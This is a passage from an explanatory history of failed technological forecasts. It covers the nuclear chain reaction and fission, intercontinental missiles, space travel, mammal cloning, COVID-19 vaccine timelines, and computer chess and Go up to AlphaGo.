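According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard visited Rutherford in Cambridge before he had this idea. He proposed a chain reaction in which helium nuclei knock protons out of light elements and the protons split lithium into more helium nuclei. Rutherford knew how rarely either step succeeds and dismissed the proposal. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office", Szilard told his friend Edward Teller. The rejection may have led Szilard to consider neutrons instead of charged particles.

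Neutrons avoid the accelerator's problem. They have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them, and a neutron that misses one nucleus simply travels on towards others. If each reaction also supplies the neutrons for the next, nobody has to spend energy on new projectiles. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from each reaction that cause another one:

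k = (neutrons released per reaction) × (fraction of them that cause a further reaction)

Suppose a reaction starts with 100 neutrons. If k is 0.9, only 35 remain after ten generations and the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the number stays at 100. If k is 1.1, the number grows to 259 after ten generations and about 1.4 million after a hundred.

The size of the material also matters, because reactions release neutrons throughout it but neutrons can escape only through its surface. A smaller share therefore escapes from a larger lump. Newcomb used the same geometry to argue against large aeroplanes, but here it makes larger size an advantage. Below a certain size, the critical mass, too many neutrons escape and k stays under 1. Szilard worked this out in a patent application in the spring of 1934.

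He still needed an element that would take in one neutron and give out two, a reaction nobody had ever seen. His favourite candidate was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the pieces it could break into, so a neutron might be enough to split it. But the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable.

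Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the £2,000 Szilard needed and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought Szilard's proposed reactions were unworkable, and that they were right about those particular reactions.

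Szilard assigned the chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty because only a government patent could stay secret. It became public in 1949. One of his 1934 applications had already named uranium and thorium as elements whose nuclei could break up and release energy, but he never tested uranium. He spent part of 1938 on indium, which didn't work. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Like Wilbur Wright in 1901, he lost hope shortly before the breakthrough, when the crucial experiment was already under way in Berlin.

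### Why fission was a surprise

In 1934, Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons and found several new kinds of radioactivity. The results suggested that uranium was absorbing neutrons and turning into heavier elements unknown in nature. Over the next four years, chemists in Berlin and Paris studied as many as sixteen sources of this radioactivity and attributed ten to elements heavier than uranium.

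Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann thought that some of the products of bombarding uranium with neutrons were radium, which is only slightly lighter than uranium. To isolate the radium, they mixed in barium, which behaves much like it chemically, and then tried to separate the two. In December 1938 they found that the radioactivity stayed with the barium. Hahn had been doing this kind of chemistry for over thirty years and trusted the result, but it implied that uranium, which has 92 protons in its nucleus, had produced barium, which has 56. They called this conclusion "a drastic step which goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics".

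Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, worked out an explanation with Frisch, her nephew. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An incoming neutron makes the drop wobble and stretch, the positive charges at the two ends push each other apart, and the drop snaps at its neck. Meitner and Frisch estimated that each split releases about 200 million electron volts, whereas the most energetic chemical reactions release a few electron volts.

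Physicists could have estimated the energy released by fission years earlier. Pulling a uranium nucleus completely apart takes about 7.6 MeV per particle, and pulling apart a nucleus half that size takes about 8.5 MeV per particle. Splitting a nucleus of 236 particles into two halves should therefore release about 236 × 0.9, or 210 MeV. Bohr struck his forehead and cried, "Oh, what fools we have been!" when Frisch told him the news.

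Physicists had some reason to doubt that atomic energy could be released. Calculations showed that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy, but not that a nucleus could be split this way. Similarly, a boulder on a hilltop would release energy by rolling down, but it may stay in a hollow forever. In four decades of experiments, nuclei had thrown off only small pieces, none bigger than a helium nucleus. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the uranium in Fermi's experiments might be breaking into large fragments, but she didn't test the idea, and hardly anyone took it up.

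Even after fission was discovered, Robert Oppenheimer, the leading theorist at Berkeley, at first dismissed it. When his colleague Luis Alvarez told him the news, Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible, using an argument about the energy barrier a nucleus would have to overcome. A few hours later Alvarez showed him the large pulses from splitting nuclei on an oscilloscope. Oppenheimer accepted the result at once, and within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons.

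### Fermi's ten percent

Szilard had the same thought when the physicist Eugene Wigner told him about fission in Princeton in January 1939. Uranium has about 1.6 neutrons for every proton, and stable elements of half its weight have fewer than 1.5, so the fragments would start with too many neutrons and would probably emit some. If they emitted enough, a chain reaction would be possible. Szilard cancelled his letter to the Admiralty and began to worry about German bombs.

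Fermi had just fled Italy and joined Columbia University, where Rabi also worked. Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi that physicists should keep the matter secret. A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that somebody could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi, who had sided with Rutherford in 1933, replied that ten percent is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of ...".

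In a later retelling, Fermi is 90 percent sure that a chain reaction is impossible. This matches his estimate of a 10 percent chance, but the new wording makes a chance that worried Rabi sound like a confident denial. It also leaves out that Fermi gave the number during an argument about secrecy. Weart goes further and writes that Fermi concluded an explosive chain reaction "would never happen". Yet he also describes a news release of 24 February 1939 in which Fermi said that a chain reaction was certainly a possibility.

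The chain reaction's success can't show that Fermi's estimate of ten percent was bad, since unlikely things sometimes happen. He had also thought of the chain reaction independently and was already preparing an experiment to look for the neutrons. The only account of the conversation comes from tapes Szilard made some two decades later, after his own view had proved right.

By that account, both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, and Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's recollection that the two rarely disagreed on scientific or technical matters. They disagreed over what to do as war approached.

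### From neutrons to the pile

Neutrons from fission were hard to detect because experimenters had to bombard the uranium with neutrons to cause fission. Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn used slow neutrons, so that any fast ones must have come from the uranium. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium and put it inside a block of beryllium, which gives off slow neutrons when radium's gamma rays strike it. On 3 March 1939, he and Zinn saw the fast neutrons after one afternoon of work. Fermi's own experiment worked once he borrowed their source.

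A team under Joliot-Curie in Paris found the neutrons independently and published first, on 18 March. The Columbia groups estimated about two neutrons per fission and the Paris team 3.5, while the true figure is about 2.5. For k to reach 1, half of the neutrons must cause another fission if each fission releases two, but only 40 percent must if it releases 2.5. The rest can escape or be absorbed by other atoms.

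That margin is small because ordinary uranium is mostly uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of the metal. A reactor therefore needs a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow the neutrons down before the uranium-238 can absorb them.

Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tried water first, and believed it would work until the physicist George Placzek showed them they were wrong. Water slows neutrons but also absorbs them. Using less water would reduce that loss, but the uranium would then absorb more neutrons. In July, Szilard's calculations suggested that graphite would work much better. Fermi had gone to Michigan for the summer to study cosmic rays, so he probably didn't think the matter was urgent.

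Bohr doubted that anyone would build a bomb, because it would need a large amount of separated uranium-235. "It would take the entire efforts of a country", he told colleagues in Princeton in April 1939. The United States eventually spent two billion dollars on the project, so he was roughly right about the effort but underestimated what governments would spend in wartime. Early in 1940, Frisch and Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, when others had expected to need tons.

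The American effort began with little money. *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, Einstein signed it, and in October 1939 a new government committee agreed to provide $6,000 for uranium and graphite. Fermi's team needed purer materials than anyone had made, because traces of some impurities could absorb enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction. They built dozens of test assemblies, or "piles", of graphite bricks and uranium, first at Columbia and then in Chicago.

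On 2 December 1942, nine years and twelve weeks after Rutherford's speech, Chicago Pile No. 1 reached a neutron multiplication factor (k) of about 1.0006, enough for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Less than four years earlier, Fermi, who led the experiment, had put the chances of a chain reaction at ten percent. The pile produced only about half a watt, so it did not yet refute the remark about commercial value in Eve's biography. A reactor first generated electricity in 1951.

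## Rockets, cloned mammals and COVID-19 vaccines, 1945 to 2020

The atomic bomb soon raised the question of whether a rocket could carry one to another continent. Germany's V-2, the most advanced rocket of the Second World War, had carried a ton of explosive about 200 miles. On 3 December 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket "is impossible today and will be impossible for many years". *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) explains Bush's reasons.

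### What Bush ruled out

In August 1957, the Soviet Union's R-7 missile flew about 4,000 miles from Kazakhstan to the Pacific near Kamchatka. That was more than eleven years after Bush's testimony, which is arguably "many years". Time's *Defense* (1964) printed a longer passage in which Bush said that nobody in the world knew how to build such a rocket, or would for "a very long period of time to come". He was right that nobody knew how at the time, but his forecast was too pessimistic.

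The longer passage also shows that Bush was talking about a "precise weapon" that could land exactly on a chosen target, such as a city. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, had been predicting "exact hits on targets of a mile square or less" anywhere in the world, as Scientific American reported that November. Bush told the senators he disagreed with Arnold. A long test flight doesn't prove that kind of accuracy. The first American intercontinental missile, the Atlas, entered service late in 1959, fourteen years after the testimony.

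Bush had gone further in private. In August 1945 he told military planners he doubted that a rocket similar to the V-2 could ever have a range of more than 1,000 miles. In a 1949 book he wrote that the V-2 was already near the limit for a single-stage rocket with chemical fuel. The formula for a rocket's speed explains why he thought so:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(weight with full tanks ÷ weight with empty tanks)

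The V-2's exhaust left the engine at about 2 km per second. A 3,000-mile shot takes a final speed of about 5.8 km per second, or roughly 6.5 after an allowance for gravity and air resistance. Later engines that burned kerosene had an exhaust speed of about 3 km per second. The formula then gives these requirements:

| Design | Full weight ÷ empty weight, per stage | Share of weight that is not fuel |
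|---|---|---|
| One stage, V-2 exhaust speed | 26 | 4% |
| Two stages, V-2 exhaust speed | 5.1 | 20% |
| One stage, kerosene engine | 8.7 | 11% |
| Two stages, kerosene engines | 2.9 | 34% |

About 30 percent of the V-2's weight was not fuel. A single-stage rocket with the same exhaust speed would have had to fit its tanks, engine and bomb into 4 percent of its weight, which was not feasible. With two stages and better engines, each stage could be about as heavily built as the V-2, although the first would have to carry the entire second stage. Bush mentioned extra stages, larger rockets and smaller payloads, but thought them too expensive. Gainor points out that Bush did not mention better fuels.

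The R-7 used both improvements. McDougall, in *Political Rains and First Fruit*, describes it as a central core surrounded by four boosters, with twenty engines in all, burning kerosene and liquid oxygen. Soviet metallurgists had not found an alloy that could withstand the heat of one very large engine, so the designer, Sergei Korolev, used many smaller ones.

Bush had a better argument about cost. Atomic bombs were scarce in 1949, and he saw no sense in putting one on an expensive rocket that might miss. The hydrogen bomb undermined this argument. The distance at which a bomb destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so a bomb 500 times as powerful can miss by about eight times as much and still destroy its target. The first hydrogen device, which the United States exploded in 1952, weighed about 60,000 pounds, but in February 1954 a committee under the mathematician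 John von Neumann predicted much lighter ones. The Air Force began its crash programme for the Atlas missile that May.

Other scientists at the 1945 hearings, including Leo Szilard, spoke favourably of missiles with atomic warheads. Bush also had some influence over whether his forecast came true. He ran the board that coordinated military research, and in 1948 he advised the Secretary of Defense that long-range missiles would be a waste. Gainor thinks Bush's influence mattered, but attributes the slow start of missile development mainly to the weakness of early atomic bombs and the technical difficulty of the missile.

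Bush had no such influence over the Soviet government. In 1949 he wrote that a regime like the Soviet one was poorly suited to pioneering work. *Origins of the USAF Space Program 1945-1956* prints this passage beside a 1947 forecast by J. E. Lipp of RAND, the Air Force's research organisation. Lipp expected that somebody, "whether in the United States or elsewhere", would soon start building a satellite.

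### Woolley and the price of the Moon

When Richard Woolley, the new Astronomer Royal, landed in London from Sydney at the start of 1956, he called talk of interplanetary travel "utter bilge". The columnist Pharos (1956) suggested in The Spectator that he deserved a medal for it. People now usually describe the remark as a blunder about Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957.

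A letter to Times Higher Education in 2004 corrected one such retelling, which had changed the words to "space travel is bunk", moved them to a few weeks before Sputnik and attributed them to Woolley's predecessor. According to the letter, a journalist had asked Woolley about flying saucers and trips to the Moon. He knew about the plans for small satellites, which the American and Soviet governments had both announced in July 1955, so Sputnik did not refute him.

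Watson gives a longer version of the remark in *Reaching for the Stars*. Woolley didn't think that "anybody will ever put up enough money", and he argued that astronomers would learn more about the universe by spending the same sum on first-class equipment. He also said that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, and the United States had spent roughly $30 billion on the Korean War, so his estimate was close. But he failed to foresee that a government would pay that much to beat a rival, and Apollo 11 landed thirteen and a half years after he spoke.

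Readers misunderstood Woolley even before Sputnik. In *Going Up*, published in The Spectator in May 1957, a reviewer from the British Interplanetary Society compared him with Simon Newcomb and placed him in a "crackpot fringe" that denied space travel was possible. But Newcomb had argued from physics, while Woolley, in the words that survive, objected to the expense.

### Cloning a mouse

To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, a biologist replaces an egg's nucleus with the nucleus of another cell, which holds nearly all of that cell's DNA. This worked in frogs when the nucleus came from an early embryo, but seldom when it came from a specialised cell. In 1981 Karl Illmensee and Peter Hoppe reported producing three live mice using nuclei from the inner cells of mouse embryos. James McGrath, Davor Solter and others could not repeat the result, as First and Prather recount.

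McGrath and Solter had a better technique than Illmensee and Hoppe, who had pierced the egg with a needle. Robl and First put the success rate of that operation at 30 to 40 percent at best. McGrath and Solter drew out the nucleus enclosed in a small piece of cell membrane, placed it against an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, and used a virus to fuse the two. This worked more than 90 percent of the time. In 1983 they exchanged nuclei between newly fertilised eggs and obtained live mice, which showed that the operation itself did not prevent normal development.

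In *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development* (1984), McGrath and Solter transferred nuclei from progressively older mouse embryos into fertilized eggs whose own nuclei had been removed. Some nuclei from two-cell embryos supported growth to a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that forms before an embryo implants in the womb. Nuclei from four-cell embryos, eight-cell embryos and the inner cells of blastocysts did not. McGrath and Solter ruled out the membrane and fluid transferred with each nucleus as the cause. They inferred that a nucleus rapidly loses its ability to direct the growth of a whole animal, and concluded that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was biologically impossible.

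McGrath and Solter were right to doubt the mouse cloning reported in 1981, but they based their conclusion about mammals on one species and one kind of recipient egg. A new embryo at first relies on molecules that the mother stored in the egg, then switches on its own genes. Mouse embryos make this change at the two-cell stage, and sheep embryos at roughly the eight- to sixteen-cell stage. A transplanted nucleus has to stop behaving like an older cell's nucleus before then. That gives it several cell divisions in a sheep but only one in a mouse.

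The other problem was the use of fertilised eggs. After fertilisation, some of the proteins that can reset a nucleus collect in the egg's own nuclei, so removing those nuclei also removes the proteins. Steen Willadsen, working in Cambridge, used unfertilised sheep eggs. He fused them with cells from eight-cell embryos and reported live lambs in March 1986, fifteen months after the mouse paper. The next year Yukio Tsunoda and colleagues produced live mice by putting nuclei from four- and eight-cell embryos into two-cell embryos whose own nuclei they had removed. The older mouse nuclei could therefore still support development, an ability McGrath and Solter thought they had lost.

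### What the Dolly team changed

Willadsen had used embryo cells. At the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, Keith Campbell and Ian Wilmut wanted to use cells grown in the laboratory, and eventually cells from an adult. Campbell thought many transfers failed because the donor cell and the egg were at different stages of the cell cycle, the sequence in which a cell copies its DNA and then divides.

Chemical signals in an unfertilised egg break down the membrane around an incoming nucleus, and the nucleus then copies its DNA. If the donor cell has already copied its DNA, the embryo ends up with too much. If the donor cell is partway through copying, its chromosomes may be damaged. The Roslin team avoided both problems by greatly reducing the growth serum in the cells' culture for five days. The starved cells stopped dividing and rested with their DNA uncopied.

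The team first tried this with cultured embryo cells and got two healthy lambs in 1995. It then fused 277 udder cells from a six-year-old ewe with eggs whose nuclei had been removed. Only 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer, and one became Dolly, born on 5 July 1996. Starving the cells may not be necessary, since another group cloned calves from dividing cells in 1998.

Dolly's odds also show how little a run of failures can prove. If each attempt has a 1 in 277 chance of producing a lamb, a laboratory that stops after 100 attempts has about a 70 percent chance of producing none.

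### Forecasts of a COVID-19 vaccine

Before 2020, the fastest new vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas et al., 2020) reported that experts expected a fast-tracked COVID-19 vaccine in about 12 to 18 months. Ordinary doctors were often more pessimistic. In the survey *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23.2 percent thought no useful vaccine would ever arrive, and 43.8 percent thought it would take at least a year.

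Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, asked specialists for dates. They contacted 72 and got answers from 28, mostly Canadian academics, with a median of 25 years' experience of vaccines. The survey ran from 23 June to 5 July 2020. Each expert gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three events in the United States or Canada. Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020) lists the typical answers, which can now be compared with what happened:

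| Event | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| Vaccine for people at highest risk | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine for the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021 (all US adults) |

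All three events came before the typical "soonest" date. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November. On 2 December, Britain authorised the vaccine Pfizer had developed with the German company BioNTech, and Canada and the United States followed within ten days. The wait from the survey was between half and two thirds as long as the best guesses implied.

The experts also gave the first large trial a 40 percent chance of failing. Setbacks were a real possibility, since AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson both had to pause trials later in the year.

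Members of the public did about as well as the experts. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) put the same questions to some 2,000 Americans and Canadians. The median American guess for general availability was August 2021, a month or two earlier than the experts'. US officials, who spoke of early 2021, came closest. In October Stephen Broomell, who co-authored the survey, described many government projections as "overly optimistic".

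Even in the autumn of 2020, the Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* used a model based on expert interviews to estimate a 50 percent chance of a successful vaccine by the end of April 2021. It did not forecast one "in the immediate future".

### Why the vaccines came sooner

The survey collected dates but not reasons, so nobody can say exactly what each expert failed to consider. Most clearly expected faster progress than usual, since they predicted a vaccine in about a year and development normally takes many. But they seem to have underestimated how much of the usual time is spent waiting.

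A company normally finishes one trial before it pays for the next, and expands production only when it expects to sell the product. In 2020 companies overlapped the trials and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments took on much of the financial risk. Moderna received $472 million from the US government as its final trial began in July. That month the government also agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion if regulators authorised them. In *Barriers Influencing Vaccine Development Timelines*, specialists gave the effect of twenty common obstacles an average rating of 5.58 for vaccines in general but 4.40 for COVID-19 vaccines. Poor financial return was among the worst obstacles for vaccines in general.

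Much of the science was also ready. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine makes the body's cells produce a piece of the virus, so designers need only the virus's genetic sequence to begin. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so it provokes less inflammation. By 2017 researchers studying MERS, another coronavirus disease, had found two small changes that keep the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Both companies used these discoveries. Chinese scientists published the new virus's sequence in January 2020, and Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March. Still, no regulator had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine, so the experts had some reason for caution.

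The severity of the pandemic also sped up the trials. Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people, gave half of them a placebo and waited until enough had fallen ill to compare the two groups. Its first analysis used 94 cases, which would have taken about twice as long to collect if the virus had been spreading half as fast. The experts could not have known in June how bad the autumn would be.

Like Woolley, the vaccine forecasters mainly misjudged effort, though they expected success within months and hardly dismissed it. Bush was wrong about engineering, and McGrath and Solter were wrong about biology. McGrath and Solter's dismissal is the only one that clearly failed within a short time, if Willadsen's lambs are the test, since Bush's and Woolley's held for more than a decade.

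## Computer chess and Go, 1957 to 2016

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote a speech for a meeting of operations researchers. They predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition", but it took forty. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints the passage, in which they also predicted that within ten years computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

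Simon and Newell had some reason for confidence. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and other programs already played passable checkers and elementary chess. They thought they had the beginnings of a theory of how people use rules of thumb to solve problems, and they thought computers could follow the same rules. They warned that successful examples were "still very few". Simon never gave up the forecast. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

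The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this sort of optimism in a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that a good player first sees which part of the board matters and only then calculates, whereas a program has to search through the possible moves, which soon become too numerous. Two years later he lost a game to MacHack, a program from MIT. The loss was embarrassing, but Dreyfus was not a master, and he was right that no program would beat the world champion that decade. His mistake, like Le Conte's about birds, was to assume that a machine would have to do the task the way nature does it, in this case the way people play chess.

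### Levy's bet

In the summer of 1968, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, in a casual game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy had easily beaten a program a few weeks earlier and thought McCarthy didn't realise how much there was in chess. He offered to bet £500, more than half of his £895 annual salary, that McCarthy was wrong. Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, asked for half of the bet.

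Others joined the bet later, as Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Seymour Papert of MIT preferred a five-year bet, but Levy thought that unfair to him and accepted a £250 bet on the original terms. The programmer Ed Kozdrowicki also bet £250. Around 1974 Michie added another £250, which brought the total to £1,250.

In August 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, in a soundproof glass booth at an exhibition in Toronto. The program could find any trick a few moves deep, so Levy made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear only beyond the depth of its search. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth he experimented with sharp tactical play and lost. He went back to quiet moves in the fifth and won it, taking the match by 3½ to 1½, but Kozdrowicki never paid his share of the bet.

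McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter. He wrote that he had expected to win with an intelligent program and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force, meaning programs that examine huge numbers of positions with little analysis of each.

Levy had made a longer forecast in 1973, quoted on the book-trading site PaperBackSwap. He wrote that he would win even if the bet ran for another ten years. He also speculated that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in "a science fiction book". His dismissal of the programs he might face in those extra ten years was narrowly correct. He beat another program in 1984 to win a second bet, then lost all four games to Deep Thought at the end of 1989, sixteen months after the extension would have ended. Dismissing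 an electronic world champion was a mistake, since a computer beat the reigning champion in 1997.

Levy gave the same reason for both, a lack of conceptual progress in more than twenty years. This was a fair description, but chess programs improved without new concepts. Computers became faster, and programmers swapped ideas at annual tournaments. Levy later thought this exchange of ideas was the main reason the programs kept getting stronger.

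That made a computer victory fairly easy to foresee in the last few years before it happened. *ComputerChess History*, written while Garry Kasparov was still unbeaten in a match, predicted that he might hold out for a few more years but that "inevitably the humans must concede". In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat him in a match, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later study by the research group AI Impacts, checked the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and found only one notable jump, in 2008, worth about four years of normal progress.

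### Why the chess recipe failed at Go

After Deep Blue's win, doubters pointed to Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, played three Taiwanese trainee professionals. It had a handicap of eleven extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and still lost one of the games.

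In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, said that it "may be a hundred years" before a computer beat humans at Go, and maybe longer. A computer did so nineteen years later, in 2016. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, said that brute-force searching was worthless for Go and that a program would have to "play smart like a person".

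Fotland had good grounds. A chess program lists every legal move, every reply, every reply to that and so on, until it has a branching tree of future positions. It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works back to the move that leads to the best score its opponent can't prevent. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, put the number of possible moves per turn at roughly 40 in chess and more than 250 in Go. The difference grows quickly with depth:

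| Moves ahead | Positions in chess | Positions in Go |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 62,500 |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 3.9 billion |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 244 trillion |

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, searching the bottom row would take 20 seconds for chess and two weeks for Go. Programmers can shorten both searches by skipping branches that obviously contain bad play, but Go remains far harder.

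Scoring the positions was an even bigger problem. In chess, adding up the pieces (nine points for a queen, one for a pawn) and allowing for where they stand gives a usable estimate of who is ahead. Go stones are all the same, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on stones across the board and on fights that haven't started. Professionals often couldn't explain how they judged a position, so programmers had no rules to copy. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors hardly improved Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

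### Monte Carlo tree search

The way out was to stop scoring unfinished positions. A finished game of Go is easy to score, so a program can play a position out to the end with random moves, many times, and count how often each side wins. A player who is well ahead will usually win more of these silly games. The French programmer Rémi Coulom combined this idea with a search tree, and in 2006 his program Crazy Stone began winning tournaments. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

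1. Follow the tree of moves examined so far down to a position at its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Add the win or loss to the record of every position on the path, and discard the random moves.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

Schaeffer and his co-authors illustrate this with a tree after four simulations, in which the program has won two games out of four overall, two out of three after one move and none out of one after another. Call the moves A and B. One sequence that produces these totals is:

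| Simulation | Path through the tree | Result | Record of A | Record of B | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Win | 1/1 | – | 1/1 |
| 2 | B | Loss | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | A, then one reply | Loss | 1/2 | 0/1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | A, then another reply | Win | 2/3 | 0/1 | 2/4 |

The program now has to choose between A, which looks better, and B, which has had only one chance. A rule called UCT, introduced in 2006, settles this by giving each move a bonus for being little explored. In its simplest form:

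score = (wins ÷ games with this move) + √(ln(all games) ÷ games with this move)

A scores 0.67 + 0.68 = 1.35 and B scores 0 + 1.18 = 1.18, so the fifth simulation goes to A. If that game is a loss, A falls to 1.13 and B rises to 1.27, so the sixth goes to B. Over many thousands of simulations, the tree grows deeper along good moves than elsewhere, so the program never has to search all 250 branches equally. On the opponent's turns in the tree, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

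At the end, the program usually plays the move with the most wins, even if another move has a higher winning rate. A move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is safer than one with 7 wins in 10.

Many processors can run random games at the same time, so extra computing power became useful again. On 22 August 2009, the program Fuego, which Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta had developed with others, beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida in March 2013 with a four-stone head start, and beat Norimoto Yoda with the same head start a year later.

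### What specialists expected

After Yoda's defeat, a journalist asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. His answer appeared in a May 2014 article, which the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) quotes. Coulom had invented the search method that AlphaGo used when it won two years later.

Coulom had reason to be cautious, since Crazy Stone needed the same four-stone handicap in 2014 as in 2013. According to the article, even ten years might be too optimistic. It also cited a puzzling result from the cognitive scientist Michael Harré. As players improved, their moves became easier to predict from the stones nearby, but near professional level they became harder to predict again. Perhaps professionals were using information from the whole board, and programs would stop improving again near that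 level.

In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning. Somebody answered that people had surely tried "lots of buzzwords". The first reader said he meant a specific algorithm, but he didn't expect it to match the best programs either. Seventeen months later, a DeepMind program that combined those two techniques with tree search beat a professional.

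In July 2014, Schaeffer and his colleagues wrote that Go programs would "eventually" play as well as grandmasters if researchers kept refining tree search and added "a dash of knowledge". They gave no date, so AlphaGo's victory did not contradict their prediction. But they also recommended not evaluating positions at all, and AlphaGo did evaluate them.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer and the best-known optimist about computer Go, was right about when a machine would reach world-champion level but wrong about the method. In *Cracking Go* (Hsu, 2007), he recalled that many early chess researchers had wanted programs to consider only moves that made sense to people. Brute force had beaten that approach in chess, and Hsu believed it could also produce a world-champion Go machine within ten years. He doubted that Monte Carlo techniques would "play a significant role". Such a machine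 was built within eight and a half years, and Monte Carlo tree search was one of its main parts.

| Forecaster | Date | When a program would match or beat the best players | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | 19 years |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, chess engineer | 2007 | Within 10 years | 8½ years |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | About 4 years | About 5 years |
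| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | Maybe 10 years | 2 years |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, games researchers | July 2014 | Eventually | 20 months |
| Michael Bowling, poker AI researcher | Early 2015 | At most 5 years | About 1 year |

Yamashita came closest by extending a line through past results. Bowling had one advantage over Coulom and Schaeffer's group, because two new results had appeared in December 2014.

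### Networks that predict moves

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the connections until the network's outputs match a set of examples. In December 2014 two groups published networks trained to predict a strong human player's next move from a Go position. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey's network, developed in Edinburgh, predicted about 44 percent of moves correctly. The network built by Chris Maddison and colleagues, including DeepMind's David Silver and Aja Huang, predicted 55 percent. Without searching ahead, it also beat GNU Go, an older conventional program, in 97 percent of games.

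Players had often called this skill intuition. It had been the main obstacle for programmers because nobody could write down its rules, but now a network could learn much of it from records of old games. The forecasts of spring and summer 2014 came too early to take this into account.

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo from such networks. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes two kinds. The policy network narrows the search by suggesting promising moves. The value network makes the search shallower by estimating who will win from a given position, so the program no longer has to rely only on playing each game out to the end. If the policy network cuts 250 possible moves to ten at each turn, for example, looking six moves ahead involves a million positions instead of 244 trillion.

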